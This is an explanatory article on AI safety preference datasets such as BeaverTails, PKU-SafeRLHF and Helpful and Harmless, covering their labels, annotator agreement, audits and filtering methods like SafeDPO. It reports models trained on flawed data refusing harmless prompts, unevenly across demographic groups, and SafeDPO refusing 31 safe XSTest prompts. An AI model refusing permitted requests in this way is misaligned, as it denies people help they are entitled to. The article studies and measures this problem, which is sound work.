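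The rule can also make a bland answer count as unsafe. When a question contains a prejudiced claim, the annotation guidelines require the answer to rebut, oppose or discourage it. An answer that simply agrees counts as unsafe, even if it adds no hateful words.

A response labelled "safe" can still be factually wrong. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks what happened on January 6th and the model describes a Ukrainian election that did not take place on that date. Annotators were to mark this as safe because the mistake has no bearing on safety, law or morality. They were to mark a response as unsafe, however, if it wrongly assured a user that eating 4,000 mg of salt is fine. A filter trained on these labels won't remove ordinary factual errors from a preference dataset.

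Several of the rules are stricter than a typical list of harms. An answer counts as unsafe if it expresses a strong opinion on a controversial topic, or if it gives someone's private details to a relative, since the model can't verify who is asking. According to the guidelines, even accurate statistics about disadvantaged groups can spread stereotypes unless the answer handles them cautiously. The rules on animals are more permissive, and don't count exterminating pests as abuse. A developer who wants a chatbot to discuss politics frankly should probably ignore the label for controversial topics, or at least review the examples that carry it.

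### Two rankings of the same answers

For the harmlessness ranking, Ji and colleagues required annotators to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. Among safe answers, annotators were to prefer those that did more to remove the risk, so a flat refusal counts as safe but ranks below an answer that adds advice, facts or legal context.

The helpfulness ranking has no such rule. Annotators had to disregard safety and correctness and judge only whether an answer gave the questioner what they wanted. If someone asks for help planning a crime, the most detailed and workable plan ranks first. Here is how the instructions would probably apply to three answers about making the dog ill:

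| Answer | Safety label | Harmlessness rank | Helpfulness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and suggests reporting the barking | Safe | 1 | 2 |
| Refuses without further comment | Safe | 2 | 3 |
| Explains what to put in the dog's food | Unsafe | 3 | 1 |

A developer can thus build opposite preference pairs from the same answers, depending on which ranking they use. If the higher-ranked answer becomes the chosen one, the harmlessness ranking produces safe-over-unsafe pairs, while the helpfulness ranking can produce unsafe-over-safe pairs, which filters are mainly meant to catch. The unsafe-over-safe pairs are not labelling mistakes. Ji and colleagues intended the helpfulness ranking to be used alongside a separate measure of harm, and a developer who trains on the helpfulness ranking alone removes that protection.

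Even the harmlessness ranking needs some filtering. When all the answers to a prompt are unsafe, the ranking still puts one of them first, which produces pairs in which the preferred answer is also unsafe. The safety labels make these pairs easy to find and drop.

### How often annotators agreed

In the larger release, annotators agreed with each other 81.68% of the time on safety labels, 62.39% on helpfulness rankings and 60.91% on harmlessness rankings. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time on which of two answers is better, and about 51% of the time on safety labels if they assigned them in the dataset's proportions. The safety labels are therefore much more reliable than the rankings, which contain a lot of noise.

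These rates limit how well any model can score. Suppose that each annotator gives the majority's verdict with probability p, independently of the others. Then two annotators agree with this probability:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 81.68% gives a p of about 0.90, so a perfect predictor of the majority's view would match one annotator's safety label about 90% of the time. The same calculation gives about 75% for helpfulness and 73% for harmlessness. Some items are surely harder than others, which lowers these limits further. A difference of two or three percentage points between guard models near the limit may mainly reflect how closely each reproduces individual annotators' quirks.

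A developer can reduce the noise by taking a majority vote over the repeated safety labels. This corrects slips but also hides real disagreements. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between annotators who misunderstood the task, those who read an ambiguous policy differently, and those with different values. Better training can fix misunderstandings and clearer wording can fix ambiguity, but when values differ, the developer has to decide whose view the filter should follow.

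To tell these causes apart, Oesterling and colleagues modelled each annotator with simple rules that predict verdicts from the concepts in a text alone. They used GPT-4o to extract 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, from BeaverTails, then determined which ones each text contained. The rules treat a text as safe unless it contains a concept or combination of concepts that makes it unsafe, so two annotators' rules can be compared directly. When the annotators were language models, the rules predicted over 80% of their verdicts. The tests included BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, but the human disagreements that the paper analyses come from another dataset.

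Ji and colleagues published their annotation guidelines for BeaverTails, with examples, in an appendix, so Oesterling and colleagues are mistaken in attributing part of the ambiguity to a lack of detailed guidelines. A developer who uses only the labels could easily miss the appendix. More worryingly, trained annotators who had the guidelines still disagreed on almost one safety label in five.

The annotators may also have agreed with one another more than a wider public would. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the range of views in the data.

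### Reward models, cost models and Safe RLHF

Ji and colleagues used the smaller release to train two models from Alpaca-7B. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings through the Bradley-Terry rule. A cost model learned the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For a pair of answers, its loss has two parts:

L = −log σ( C(more harmful) − C(less harmful) ) − log σ( s · C(answer) )

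C is the cost the model assigns to an answer, given its prompt. The first part pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The second part applies to each answer separately. In it, s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, so training pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A ranking alone could not set that zero point, because it doesn't show whether the better of two answers is safe.

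On test data, the reward model picked the more helpful answer 78.13% of the time. The cost model picked the less harmful answer 74.37% of the time and gave 95.62% of answers a cost with the correct sign. All three figures are a little above the limits implied by the agreement rates, but the comparison is rough because those rates come from the larger release. The same answer also appears in several comparisons, so a random split between training and test data would have put some of the test answers in the training data too.

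The reward scores had no significant correlation with the safety labels. A developer therefore can't expect to remove harmful answers from a dataset by discarding those with a low helpfulness score.

The team then trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning that raises the following quantity, where R is the reward:

R − λ · C

The weight λ grows during training when the average cost of the model's answers is positive, and shrinks when it is negative. If λ is 2, a detailed harmful answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1 scores 3 − 2 = 1, while a safe answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1 scores 1 + 2 = 3. Training would favour the safe answer even though it is less helpful.

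For comparison, annotators also ranked answers by helpfulness and harmlessness combined, and Ji and colleagues trained another version of Alpaca-7B on that ranking. Other versions replaced the cost model with 14 separate harm classifiers, or used Anthropic's existing preference data. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each version's answers over those of the original Alpaca-7B.

| Training signal | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
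|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings, with a cost model | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| 14 classifiers, highest probability as the cost | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| 14 classifiers, average probability as the cost | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One mixed ranking | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Anthropic's preference data | 64.93% | 66.21% |

Separate rankings beat the mixed ranking by 20 percentage points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness. Some of that gap may come from the training method, since the mixed-ranking version had no adjustable λ. Averaging the 14 classifiers' probabilities worked worse than taking the highest one, perhaps because an answer that is extremely harmful in one category can still have a low average if the other 13 scores are low. A filter that averaged a classifier's category scores would have the same problem.

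These 2023 results come from a weak model that readily answered harmful questions, so it had plenty of room to improve. They support labelling helpfulness and harm separately, but they don't show how much a current chat model would gain.

### PKU-SafeRLHF and degrees of harm

A safety label treats a rude prank and a bomb plot alike. The successor to BeaverTails, which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, grades unsafe answers as well as categorising them. It has 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, 19 harm categories and three severity levels:

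- **Minor** harm has small, short-lived effects on individuals, who can recover without outside help.
- **Moderate** harm usually breaks the law and may hurt individuals badly or affect a group to a limited extent. It calls for help from professionals or the government.
- **Severe** harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery requires national or international resources.

Of the unsafe answers, 13.5% are minor, 72.5% moderate and 14% severe. With these labels, a developer could delete severe examples automatically and send minor ones for review. But the levels are hard to detect. A moderation model that the team trained on the data classified only 64% of the severe cases as severe, and 47% of the minor cases as minor. A filter that deleted only the answers this model classified as severe would leave more than a third of the severe ones in the dataset, though the model may have classified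 many of those as moderate or minor.

The newer dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, also has less of the garbled and meaningless text that high temperatures had produced in some BeaverTails answers. Three Alpaca models wrote one answer per prompt at default settings and ten more at a higher temperature. The team then removed the garbled answers and kept good ones that differed from each other, which reduced unclear text by 32% compared with BeaverTails. A guard model trained on rambling answers may learn cues that are missing from a modern chatbot's fluent ones.

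A team of more than 28 people labelled PKU-SafeRLHF together with AI, which made the labels more consistent, according to the dataset's paper. Most of the prompts are synthetic, with one language model writing 63.6% and another 14.0%. The dataset covers a broader range of subjects than BeaverTails, but its questions are less likely to resemble what people type. As in BeaverTails, annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but they also provided single rankings that trade off the two.

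### When another policy reverses the verdict

Suleymanov and colleagues used their *CourtGuard* debate system to check a small sample of BeaverTails labels against the policies of MLCommons and OpenAI. Where the system disagreed with a label, three people reviewed the case, and they changed the label only if all three accepted the system's reasoning. They reversed 14.67% of the labels, which corresponds to 22 out of 150. (The paper also gives the sample size as 180, but the percentage does not fit that number.)

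The paper gives three reasons for the reversals. BeaverTails labels a question and answer together, while other policies may treat a harmful question as a problem in itself. Its categories are broader and more subjective than the MLCommons list, especially those for controversial topics and unethical behaviour. Finally, some cases are borderline, as the annotators' agreement rate suggests.

The first reason would turn safe labels into unsafe ones, but all five reversals the paper prints for BeaverTails go from unsafe to safe. One answer describes the foxglove plant and warns that it can be toxic. Another explains what forensic investigators look for when they find a body. Neither seems unsafe under the BeaverTails guidelines, so the unsafe labels look like annotators' mistakes, perhaps reactions to alarming words.

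Differences in policy better explain other reversals. One answer gives the sex and race of American taxi drivers, which MLCommons permits as neutral information. An annotator following the BeaverTails guidelines could reasonably have marked it unsafe for presenting racial statistics without a caution. A developer should fix the foxglove label under any policy, but should change the taxi label only if the chatbot's policy allows such answers.

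The 14.67% figure does not estimate how many BeaverTails labels are wrong, because the reviewers looked only at cases where *CourtGuard* disagreed with the annotators and so could not find errors that both had made. The paper's reported scores also imply that roughly nine in ten of the sampled pairs had unsafe labels, compared with just over half in the full dataset. The audit therefore mostly tests for false alarms and offers little evidence about harmful answers that annotators marked as safe.

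The corrections still raised measured accuracy substantially. Llama Guard 4's accuracy on the sample rose from 50% to 63%, and WildGuard's from 80% to 89%, although neither model had changed. Llama Guard 4's low initial score partly reflected a difference in policy, because it uses the MLCommons categories. The strongest version of *CourtGuard* rose from 75% to 89%, but it had an advantage because reviewers could change a label only in its favour.

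Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled BeaverTails data on a larger scale in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They combined 4,425 BeaverTails examples with examples from eight other datasets under one list of 15 categories. Three language models from different companies each labelled every example. All three agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 of the 32,460 examples, and people decided the remaining 38%. This procedure reserves human effort for disputed examples, but nobody checks for mistakes that all three models share.

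In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) kept the original safe and unsafe verdicts but used Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, to assign new harm categories. They needed these categories to train a router, a component that sends each harmful answer to the add-on best suited to correcting it. The router's accuracy therefore partly measures how well it matches Granite Guardian's labels, including the wrong ones.

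### Four uses, and the problem of testing on training data

Researchers use BeaverTails in four main ways, and each depends on different labels.

Developers can take chosen and rejected answers for tuning from either ranking, as Zhou and colleagues did, or build pairs from the safety labels alone. Campbell and colleagues kept only prompts with both safe and unsafe answers, then paired each unsafe answer with every safe answer to the same prompt. They trained their add-ons to turn the unsafe answer into the safe one. This method avoids the noisy rankings, but a prompt with three safe and three unsafe answers produces nine pairs, so a few prompts can dominate the data.

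To study a filter, researchers can mix a known number of unsafe answers from BeaverTails into clean data and count how many the filter removes. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also use the dataset to train a harmful assistant. They released it under a licence that forbids commercial use.

Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on BeaverTails and compared it with GPT-4 and human judges on answers to 140 prompts. The three mostly agreed, though GPT-4 matched the humans more closely than the trained model did. They also tested Perspective and the 2023 version of OpenAI's Moderation API. Perspective gave low scores to harmful advice about terrorism, drugs and animal abuse, and adding harmless text to a harmful answer lowered its scores further. OpenAI's service flagged none of the Alpaca models' answers on terrorism, privacy, or drugs and weapons, even though the trained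 model, GPT-4 and the humans had each flagged at least half of them. Ten prompts per category are enough to show large gaps like these but too few to measure error rates precisely.

**Testing guard models.** Researchers also use the safety labels to test guard models. This conflicts with the previous use because a guard model has an unfair advantage on data it was trained on. It may have memorised the examples, and even if the test examples are new to it, it has learned the same annotators' habits. For instance, a model trained on BeaverTails learns to flag strong political opinions, which raises its score on a BeaverTails test but would lower its score under a policy that allows such opinions.

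Mo and colleagues measured the advantage with F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. Without extra training, the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 80% on their combined test set. After fine-tuning on other examples from the same sources, including BeaverTails, it scored 91%, but it scored only 37% on two datasets held out of training. Harmful texts make up less than a quarter of those two datasets, which by itself lowers F1. Accuracy fell less, from 89% to 81%. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 90% on the combined test set after fine-tuning, and its F1 of 66% on the two held-out datasets was higher than Qwen3Guard's.

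The problem affects the BeaverTails moderation model, the guard models that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned, and the moderation model in the PKU-SafeRLHF paper. That last model reached 93% accuracy on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, against 88% for Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 2 applied its own categories to unfamiliar data, so the gap does not show that it is the worse filter.

The original Llama Guard was trained on prompts from Anthropic's red-team conversations, which BeaverTails also drew on. Some prompts may therefore appear in both, but the answers and labels are different, so this overlap matters less than training on BeaverTails itself. Before relying on any other guard model's BeaverTails score, a developer should check whether its training sources include BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF or Anthropic's red-team data. If the sources aren't listed, freshly labelled examples from the developer's own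 dataset are a better test.

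## Preferred answers that are themselves harmful

A preference label records only which of two answers is better, so people sometimes choose a harmful answer because the other is worse. BeaverTails includes safety labels that can be used to find such choices, but many preference datasets have none. In one of the most widely used of these, researchers found that close to half of the answers chosen as "harmless" were harmful.

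### An audit of the Helpful and Harmless dataset

Anthropic published its Helpful and Harmless dataset in 2022. Within two years, more than 1,000 papers had cited it and developers had trained more than 200 models on it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) describes how crowdworkers produced its two parts. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked a model for advice and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two, judging only harm, and the other answer was recorded as the preferred one. Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined to get a wider variety of conversations.

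The auditors first read 400 of the chosen "harmless" conversations to develop a set of categories. They then labelled 4,200 conversations by hand, a random 10% of the chosen conversations in the harmless part. They accepted the crowdworkers' own ideas of harm and counted an answer as acceptable only if the model declined the request.

| Category | Share | What the chosen answer does |
|---|---|---|
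| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and offers advice |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Fails to answer: nonsense, a repeated question, or "I don't understand" |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Gives the user what they asked for, or expresses harmful opinions about a minority |

With a sample this large, chance would move the harmful share by only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The auditors' judgment is a bigger source of error, because they labelled the sample themselves and read each conversation only once. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That corresponds to the same label on about 70% of conversations. For example, two annotators disagreed about whether a lukewarm answer about Black Lives Matter was harmful or acceptable.

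The two counts of harmful answers were close, however, at 162 and 170, so the overall shares are more reliable than any single label. The second set of counts adds up to 413 instead of 400, so the paper must contain a small error. The categories also fit some conversations poorly. A few crowdworkers asked about alphabet soup or whether time only flows forward, and a model has no reason to refuse such questions.

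Chehbouni and colleagues trained a small classifier on their labels, ran it on the whole harmless part, and got similar results. The classifier correctly identified 81% of harmful answers but only 52% of acceptable ones, so it adds little to the manual count.

The audit also reports that 45% of the preferred options in BeaverTails were harmful. This figure covers only preferred answers, while the dataset's overall split between safe and unsafe labels covers every question-answer pair. The audit doesn't specify whether "preferred" refers to the helpfulness ranking or the harmlessness ranking.

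### The less bad of two answers

Crowdworkers could not reject both answers. In one conversation from the dataset, a user who claims to be a detective considers framing a homeless man for murder. The rejected answer suggests also accusing him of an earlier killing. The chosen answer asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick from instead. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice" because the label makes it look as if the crowdworker approved of the answer, when they only found it less bad than the other.

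The unhelpful answers arise for the same reason. When one answer is gibberish and the other is abusive, someone who must avoid harm will sensibly choose the gibberish.

Preference tuning cannot determine from comparisons alone which answers are acceptable, because the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards. If harm is scored from 0 to 10 and the reward is the negative of that score, an answer with a harm of 1 would beat one with a harm of 3 about 88% of the time, and an answer with a harm of 7 would beat one with a harm of 9 equally often. More comparisons would make the ranking more precise but would not establish where acceptable answers begin. Finding that point requires judging each answer on its own, as BeaverTails' safety labels do.

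*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) also found this problem in the Helpful and Harmless data. It identifies six sources of unreliable labels in a sample of the dataset and attributes most of the unreliability to harmful suggestions in both answers (39%), misinformation in both (36%) and differing criteria for what makes an answer better (25%). These percentages appear to be shares of the problem cases, so the 39% isn't an independent estimate of what the audit measured at 43.7%.

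Developers can reduce the problem during data collection by giving annotators more answers to choose from. If each answer were harmful with probability q, independently of the others, and annotators always chose a harmless answer when there was one, the preferred answer of two would be harmful with probability q². A result of 43.7% would imply a q of about 66%, and with four answers the share would fall to 19%. The real improvement would be smaller, since a model that gives one harmful answer to a prompt is likely to give another. When every sampled answer is harmful, the developer can instruct the model to write a refusal, as in the *Index SLM Technical Report*.

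### What models learned from the data

To find out what the dataset teaches, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on it. They picked these older models because none had gone through extensive safety training, so any caution would come from the dataset. Each model first imitated the chosen answers for one pass through the data, then went through two passes of DPO with a β of 0.1. The researchers repeated this with three versions of the dataset:

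- The helpful part alone has 118,263 training pairs and provides a baseline without safety training.
- The full dataset has 160,800 training pairs.
- The filtered version has 154,076. It leaves out every pair whose prompt contains one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

The researchers used the filter to test whether models learn to associate identity terms with harm, and they stress that they didn't intend the filtered data as an improved dataset. They gave each model the XSTest prompts, sampled 25 answers per prompt, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

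| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| | Filtered | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| | Filtered | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| | Filtered | 59.3% | 21.4% |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. Some of these refusals look more like confusion than caution. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset replied that it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. The models had apparently learned to respond this way from the unhelpful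 chosen answers. If safety is measured by counting phrases like "I'm sorry", these failures are counted as safe responses.

Over-refusal also varied by the demographic group mentioned in the prompt. The researchers took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, half of them safe, and rewrote each one once for each of the 50 identity terms. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with the word "older".

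This pattern roughly follows the training data. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the data, where users were provoking the model, while "young" and "old" appear more often in the helpful part. Training on the filtered data lowered refusals for almost every term.

The filter removed only 4% of the pairs but cut GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts by about a third. It didn't reduce Pythia's over-refusal on XSTest, and it made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Deleting every prompt that mentions a group is too broad, since it also removes examples of good answers to bigoted questions.

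Training on the full dataset made the models less toxic, despite its harmful chosen answers. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, GPT-2 had a 54% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts after training on the helpful part alone, and a 16% chance after training on the full dataset. This fits how DPO works, because the update still favours the less harmful answer when both are harmful but the rejected one is worse. The SFT stage before DPO lacks this protection because it trains the model to copy the chosen answers. Developers who use those answers for SFT therefore have even more reason to check them for harm.

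None of the experiment's three versions removes only the pairs with harmful chosen answers, so the results don't show how much damage those answers did. The experiment does support the auditors' view that some of the supposed conflict between helpfulness and safety comes from poor data. A model can explain how to end a contract, for example, without being any less safe. Half of the 100 prominent papers the auditors surveyed mention such a conflict, usually as an unavoidable result of making models safer.

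### Two rules for keeping a pair

A filter can restore the missing absolute standard by scoring both answers for risk. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, use two rules to select pairs for training their small safety add-on. If S is the risk score, they keep a pair only if both of these conditions hold:

| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sufficient margin | \|S(rejected) − S(chosen)\| > τ_margin |
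| Acceptable winner | S(chosen) < τ_winner |

The margin rule removes pairs in which the two answers are about equally risky, because they provide little information about safety. The acceptable-winner rule removes pairs whose chosen answer is too risky, even if the rejected answer is worse. This rule would have removed the conversation about framing a homeless man if the classifier had recognised the chosen answer as harmful.

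For toxicity, Arif and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each prompt from the original model and 25 from a safer one, then scored them with Perspective, setting the margin to 0.3 and the limit to 0.5. They used the safer model's least toxic answer as the chosen one and a sufficiently more toxic answer from the original model as the rejected one. For harmful requests, they used Llama Guard 3's verdicts instead of scores and kept a pair only if the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe.

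As printed, the margin rule uses the absolute difference between the scores, so a pair can pass even when the chosen answer is the riskier one. For example, a chosen answer with a score of 0.45 and a rejected one with a score of 0.05 would satisfy both conditions. The way Arif and colleagues select their pairs should prevent this, but a developer who applies the rules to an existing dataset should drop the absolute value and require S(rejected) − S(chosen) > τ_margin.

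The add-on consists of 50 trainable vectors placed in front of the prompt, and the model itself stays unchanged. It reduced the share of prompts for which at least one of five answers was toxic:

| Model | Toxic prompts, before | Toxic prompts, after | MMLU accuracy, before | MMLU accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
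| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

Only Aya-23 lost much accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Fluency declined more than accuracy. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to another language model, rose for all three models, from 8.2 to 13.9 for Llama-3. In a separate evaluation with 25 answers per prompt, the patched Llama-3 still gave at least one toxic answer for 45.8% of prompts.

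The add-on lowered the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from around 70% to 0% in three models. But Llama Guard 3 both selected the training pairs and graded the results, so the true rates may be higher. Perspective had the same two roles in the toxicity experiment. Arif and colleagues call the selection rules essential, but they didn't train an add-on without the rules or with only one of them. The improvement could come mostly from having a safer model write the chosen answers.

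### SafeDPO: from a hard constraint to new labels

The two rules discard every pair whose chosen answer is unsafe. Kim and colleagues instead start from a statement of what the finished model should do and work out from it how to handle such pairs. They derive their method, SafeDPO, in five steps.

**1. State the goal.** Let c(x, y) be the harm of answer y to prompt x, with anything above 0 counting as unsafe. The ideal model maximises

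E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model can give

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The only new part is SafeDPO's hard constraint, which allows no unsafe answers. Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, so nine answers with a cost of −1 could offset one with a cost of 9.

A new reward r_c can include the safety constraint by equalling the original reward r(x, y) for a safe answer and minus infinity for an unsafe one. A model that maximises r_c has to avoid unsafe answers.

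**3. Solve for the best model.** The known result behind DPO gives

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r_c(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an unsafe answer the exponential is 0, so its probability is 0 too.

A small example shows the effect. Take β = 1 and a prompt with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best model, no constraint | Best model, with constraint |
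|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and unsafe | 50% | 3 | 91% | 0% |
| Safe with useful advice | 30% | 1 | 7% | 80% |
| Bare refusal | 20% | 0 | 2% | 20% |

Training on helpfulness without the constraint would make the unsafe answer dominant. The constraint gives all the probability to the safe answers, and their rewards still determine which of them is more likely.

The Bradley-Terry rule now uses r_c as the reward. When both answers are safe, nothing changes. When only one is safe, the difference in reward is infinite, so the safe answer wins with certainty. When both are unsafe, the ideal model gives neither any probability, and the pair drops out.

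**5. Change the data accordingly.** Nobody has to estimate r or c, because the safety labels are enough to make the changes:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the pair |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the two answers |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops the pair |

The developer then runs ordinary DPO on the result. Cherednichenko and Klypa describe the same swapping and dropping in their review of the method.

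Kim and colleagues add one more setting, a safety margin Δ. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, the loss becomes

L = −log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − Δ )

with y_w now the safe answer. Pairs of two safe answers keep the ordinary loss. At the start of training, a Δ of 10 raises the weight on the update from 0.5 to almost 1. The bigger difference comes later. Once the gap between the implicit rewards reaches 10, ordinary DPO has practically stopped pushing, whereas with the margin the weight is still 0.5.

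*BSO* criticises the margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the best possible model unchanged, but this answers only part of the criticism, because real training stops well short of that model and the margin can still change the result. In their tests, a margin (Δ) of 50 made answers less helpful.

The derivation also assumes that the reference model has at least a small chance of giving a safe answer to every prompt, which is plausible because it can nearly always refuse. The assumption that the safety labels are correct is more doubtful. Because the method applies an infinite penalty to any answer labeled unsafe, it treats borderline cases as seriously as obvious ones.

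### The same pairs under each rule

The invented pairs below show where the methods disagree. Scores run from 0 to 1. The margin is 0.3, the limit for a chosen answer is 0.5, and SafeDPO treats scores of 0.5 or higher as unsafe. The margin column uses the rule as printed, with its absolute value.

| Chosen | Rejected | Margin rule | Acceptable-winner rule | Both rules together | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
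| 0.04 | 0.08 | Fails | Passes | Drop | Keep |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | Passes | Passes | Keep | Keep |
| 0.93 | 0.06 | Passes | Fails | Drop | Swap |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | Passes | Fails | Drop | Drop |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | Passes | Passes | Keep | Keep |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | Fails | Passes | Drop | Keep |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | Fails | Fails | Drop | Swap |

The pair with scores of 0.60 and 0.97 shows the typical problem in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. The margin rule alone would keep this pair because the chosen answer is much less harmful than the rejected one, so removing it requires an absolute limit on the chosen answer's score.

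Arif and colleagues' margin rule drops the first pair because both answers are harmless, as they would be for a question about cooking or homework, so their risk scores hardly differ. That makes sense for a dataset that teaches only safety, but in a general preference dataset the rule would delete most of the pairs that teach the model to be useful. A developer could avoid this by applying the margin only when at least one answer is unsafe.

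The last two pairs differ by less than a typical classifier's error, yet SafeDPO keeps one, swaps the other, and applies the full safety margin to both. The margin rule discards both pairs, which is better here.

None of these rules detects an unhelpful chosen answer. If a perfect filter removed every pair with a harmful chosen answer from the harmless part of the Helpful and Harmless dataset, 79% of the remaining chosen answers would be nonsense, repetition or confusion by the audit's figures, up from 44.5%. The other 21% would be acceptable. The filtered data might well teach a model to say "I don't understand" even more often. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers would fix few pairs, because when crowdworkers chose a harmful answer, the other was usually worse. Such a dataset needs a quality check or newly written answers as well as a safety filter.

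### What SafeDPO gained and what it cost

Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. They started from an Alpaca-7B model already trained with SFT on the same data. One comparison method, DPO-SafeBetter, drops every pair with an unsafe chosen answer and runs DPO on the rest. The table shows helpfulness as scored by a reward model, on a scale where the SFT model scores 0 and DPO on the helpfulness ranking scores 10. The last two columns give results on XSTest.

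| Method | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 | Helpfulness | Safe answers to unsafe XSTest prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0 | not given | not given |
| DPO, helpfulness ranking | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10 | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.1 | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness ranking | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.5 | 81.5% | 4.0% |
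| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.2 | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.6 | 100% | 12.4% |

Training on the helpfulness ranking made the model less safe than it was after SFT. Removing the pairs with unsafe chosen answers reversed this loss of safety and preserved most of the helpfulness score, but the model still gave unsafe answers to about half of the test prompts.

DPO-SafeBetter and SafeDPO use the same data, except that DPO-SafeBetter deletes the pairs that SafeDPO swaps. SafeDPO also uses the margin Δ, but that explains little of the gap in safety. When both used a Δ of 10, DPO-SafeBetter gave safe answers 62.1% of the time and SafeDPO 97.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from swapping, because the deleted pairs contained safe answers to exactly the prompts on which the helpfulness ranking favoured the harmful answer.

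A developer who has harmlessness rankings can get close to this result without swapping. DPO on those rankings with a Δ of 10 gave safe answers 93.9% of the time, with a helpfulness score of 3.4 against SafeDPO's 4.9 in the same comparison. SafeDPO has the practical advantage of not needing harmlessness rankings. It also trains in 23 minutes, against nearly ten hours for Safe RLHF including its reward and cost models. SafeDPO's share of safe answers stayed between 95% and 98% in models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

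The measured loss of helpfulness depends heavily on the evaluator. SafeDPO is only about half as helpful as DPO-SafeBetter by the reward model's scores, but GPT-4 rated SafeDPO higher, at 8.1 to 5.4. However, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to mark harmful answers as unhelpful even when they do what the user asked.

Human annotators rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 43% and 86.8% for the SFT model. They were instructed to count a detailed answer about abusing a pet as helpful and a kind attempt to dissuade the user as unhelpful. Much of the apparent loss in helpfulness is therefore the intended effect of refusing harmful requests. When Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with DPO-SafeBetter only in cases where both had answered safely, GPT-5.1 rated SafeDPO more helpful 69% of the time.

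Over-refusal shows the drawback more clearly, since every refusal of a harmless prompt is a mistake. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 31 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, while DPO-SafeBetter refused one. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the hard constraint, which excludes answers that resemble unsafe ones. The training data may also contribute, since PKU-SafeRLHF contains many harmful questions but few harmless ones that sound alarming, and swapping or dropping pairs cannot add more of them.

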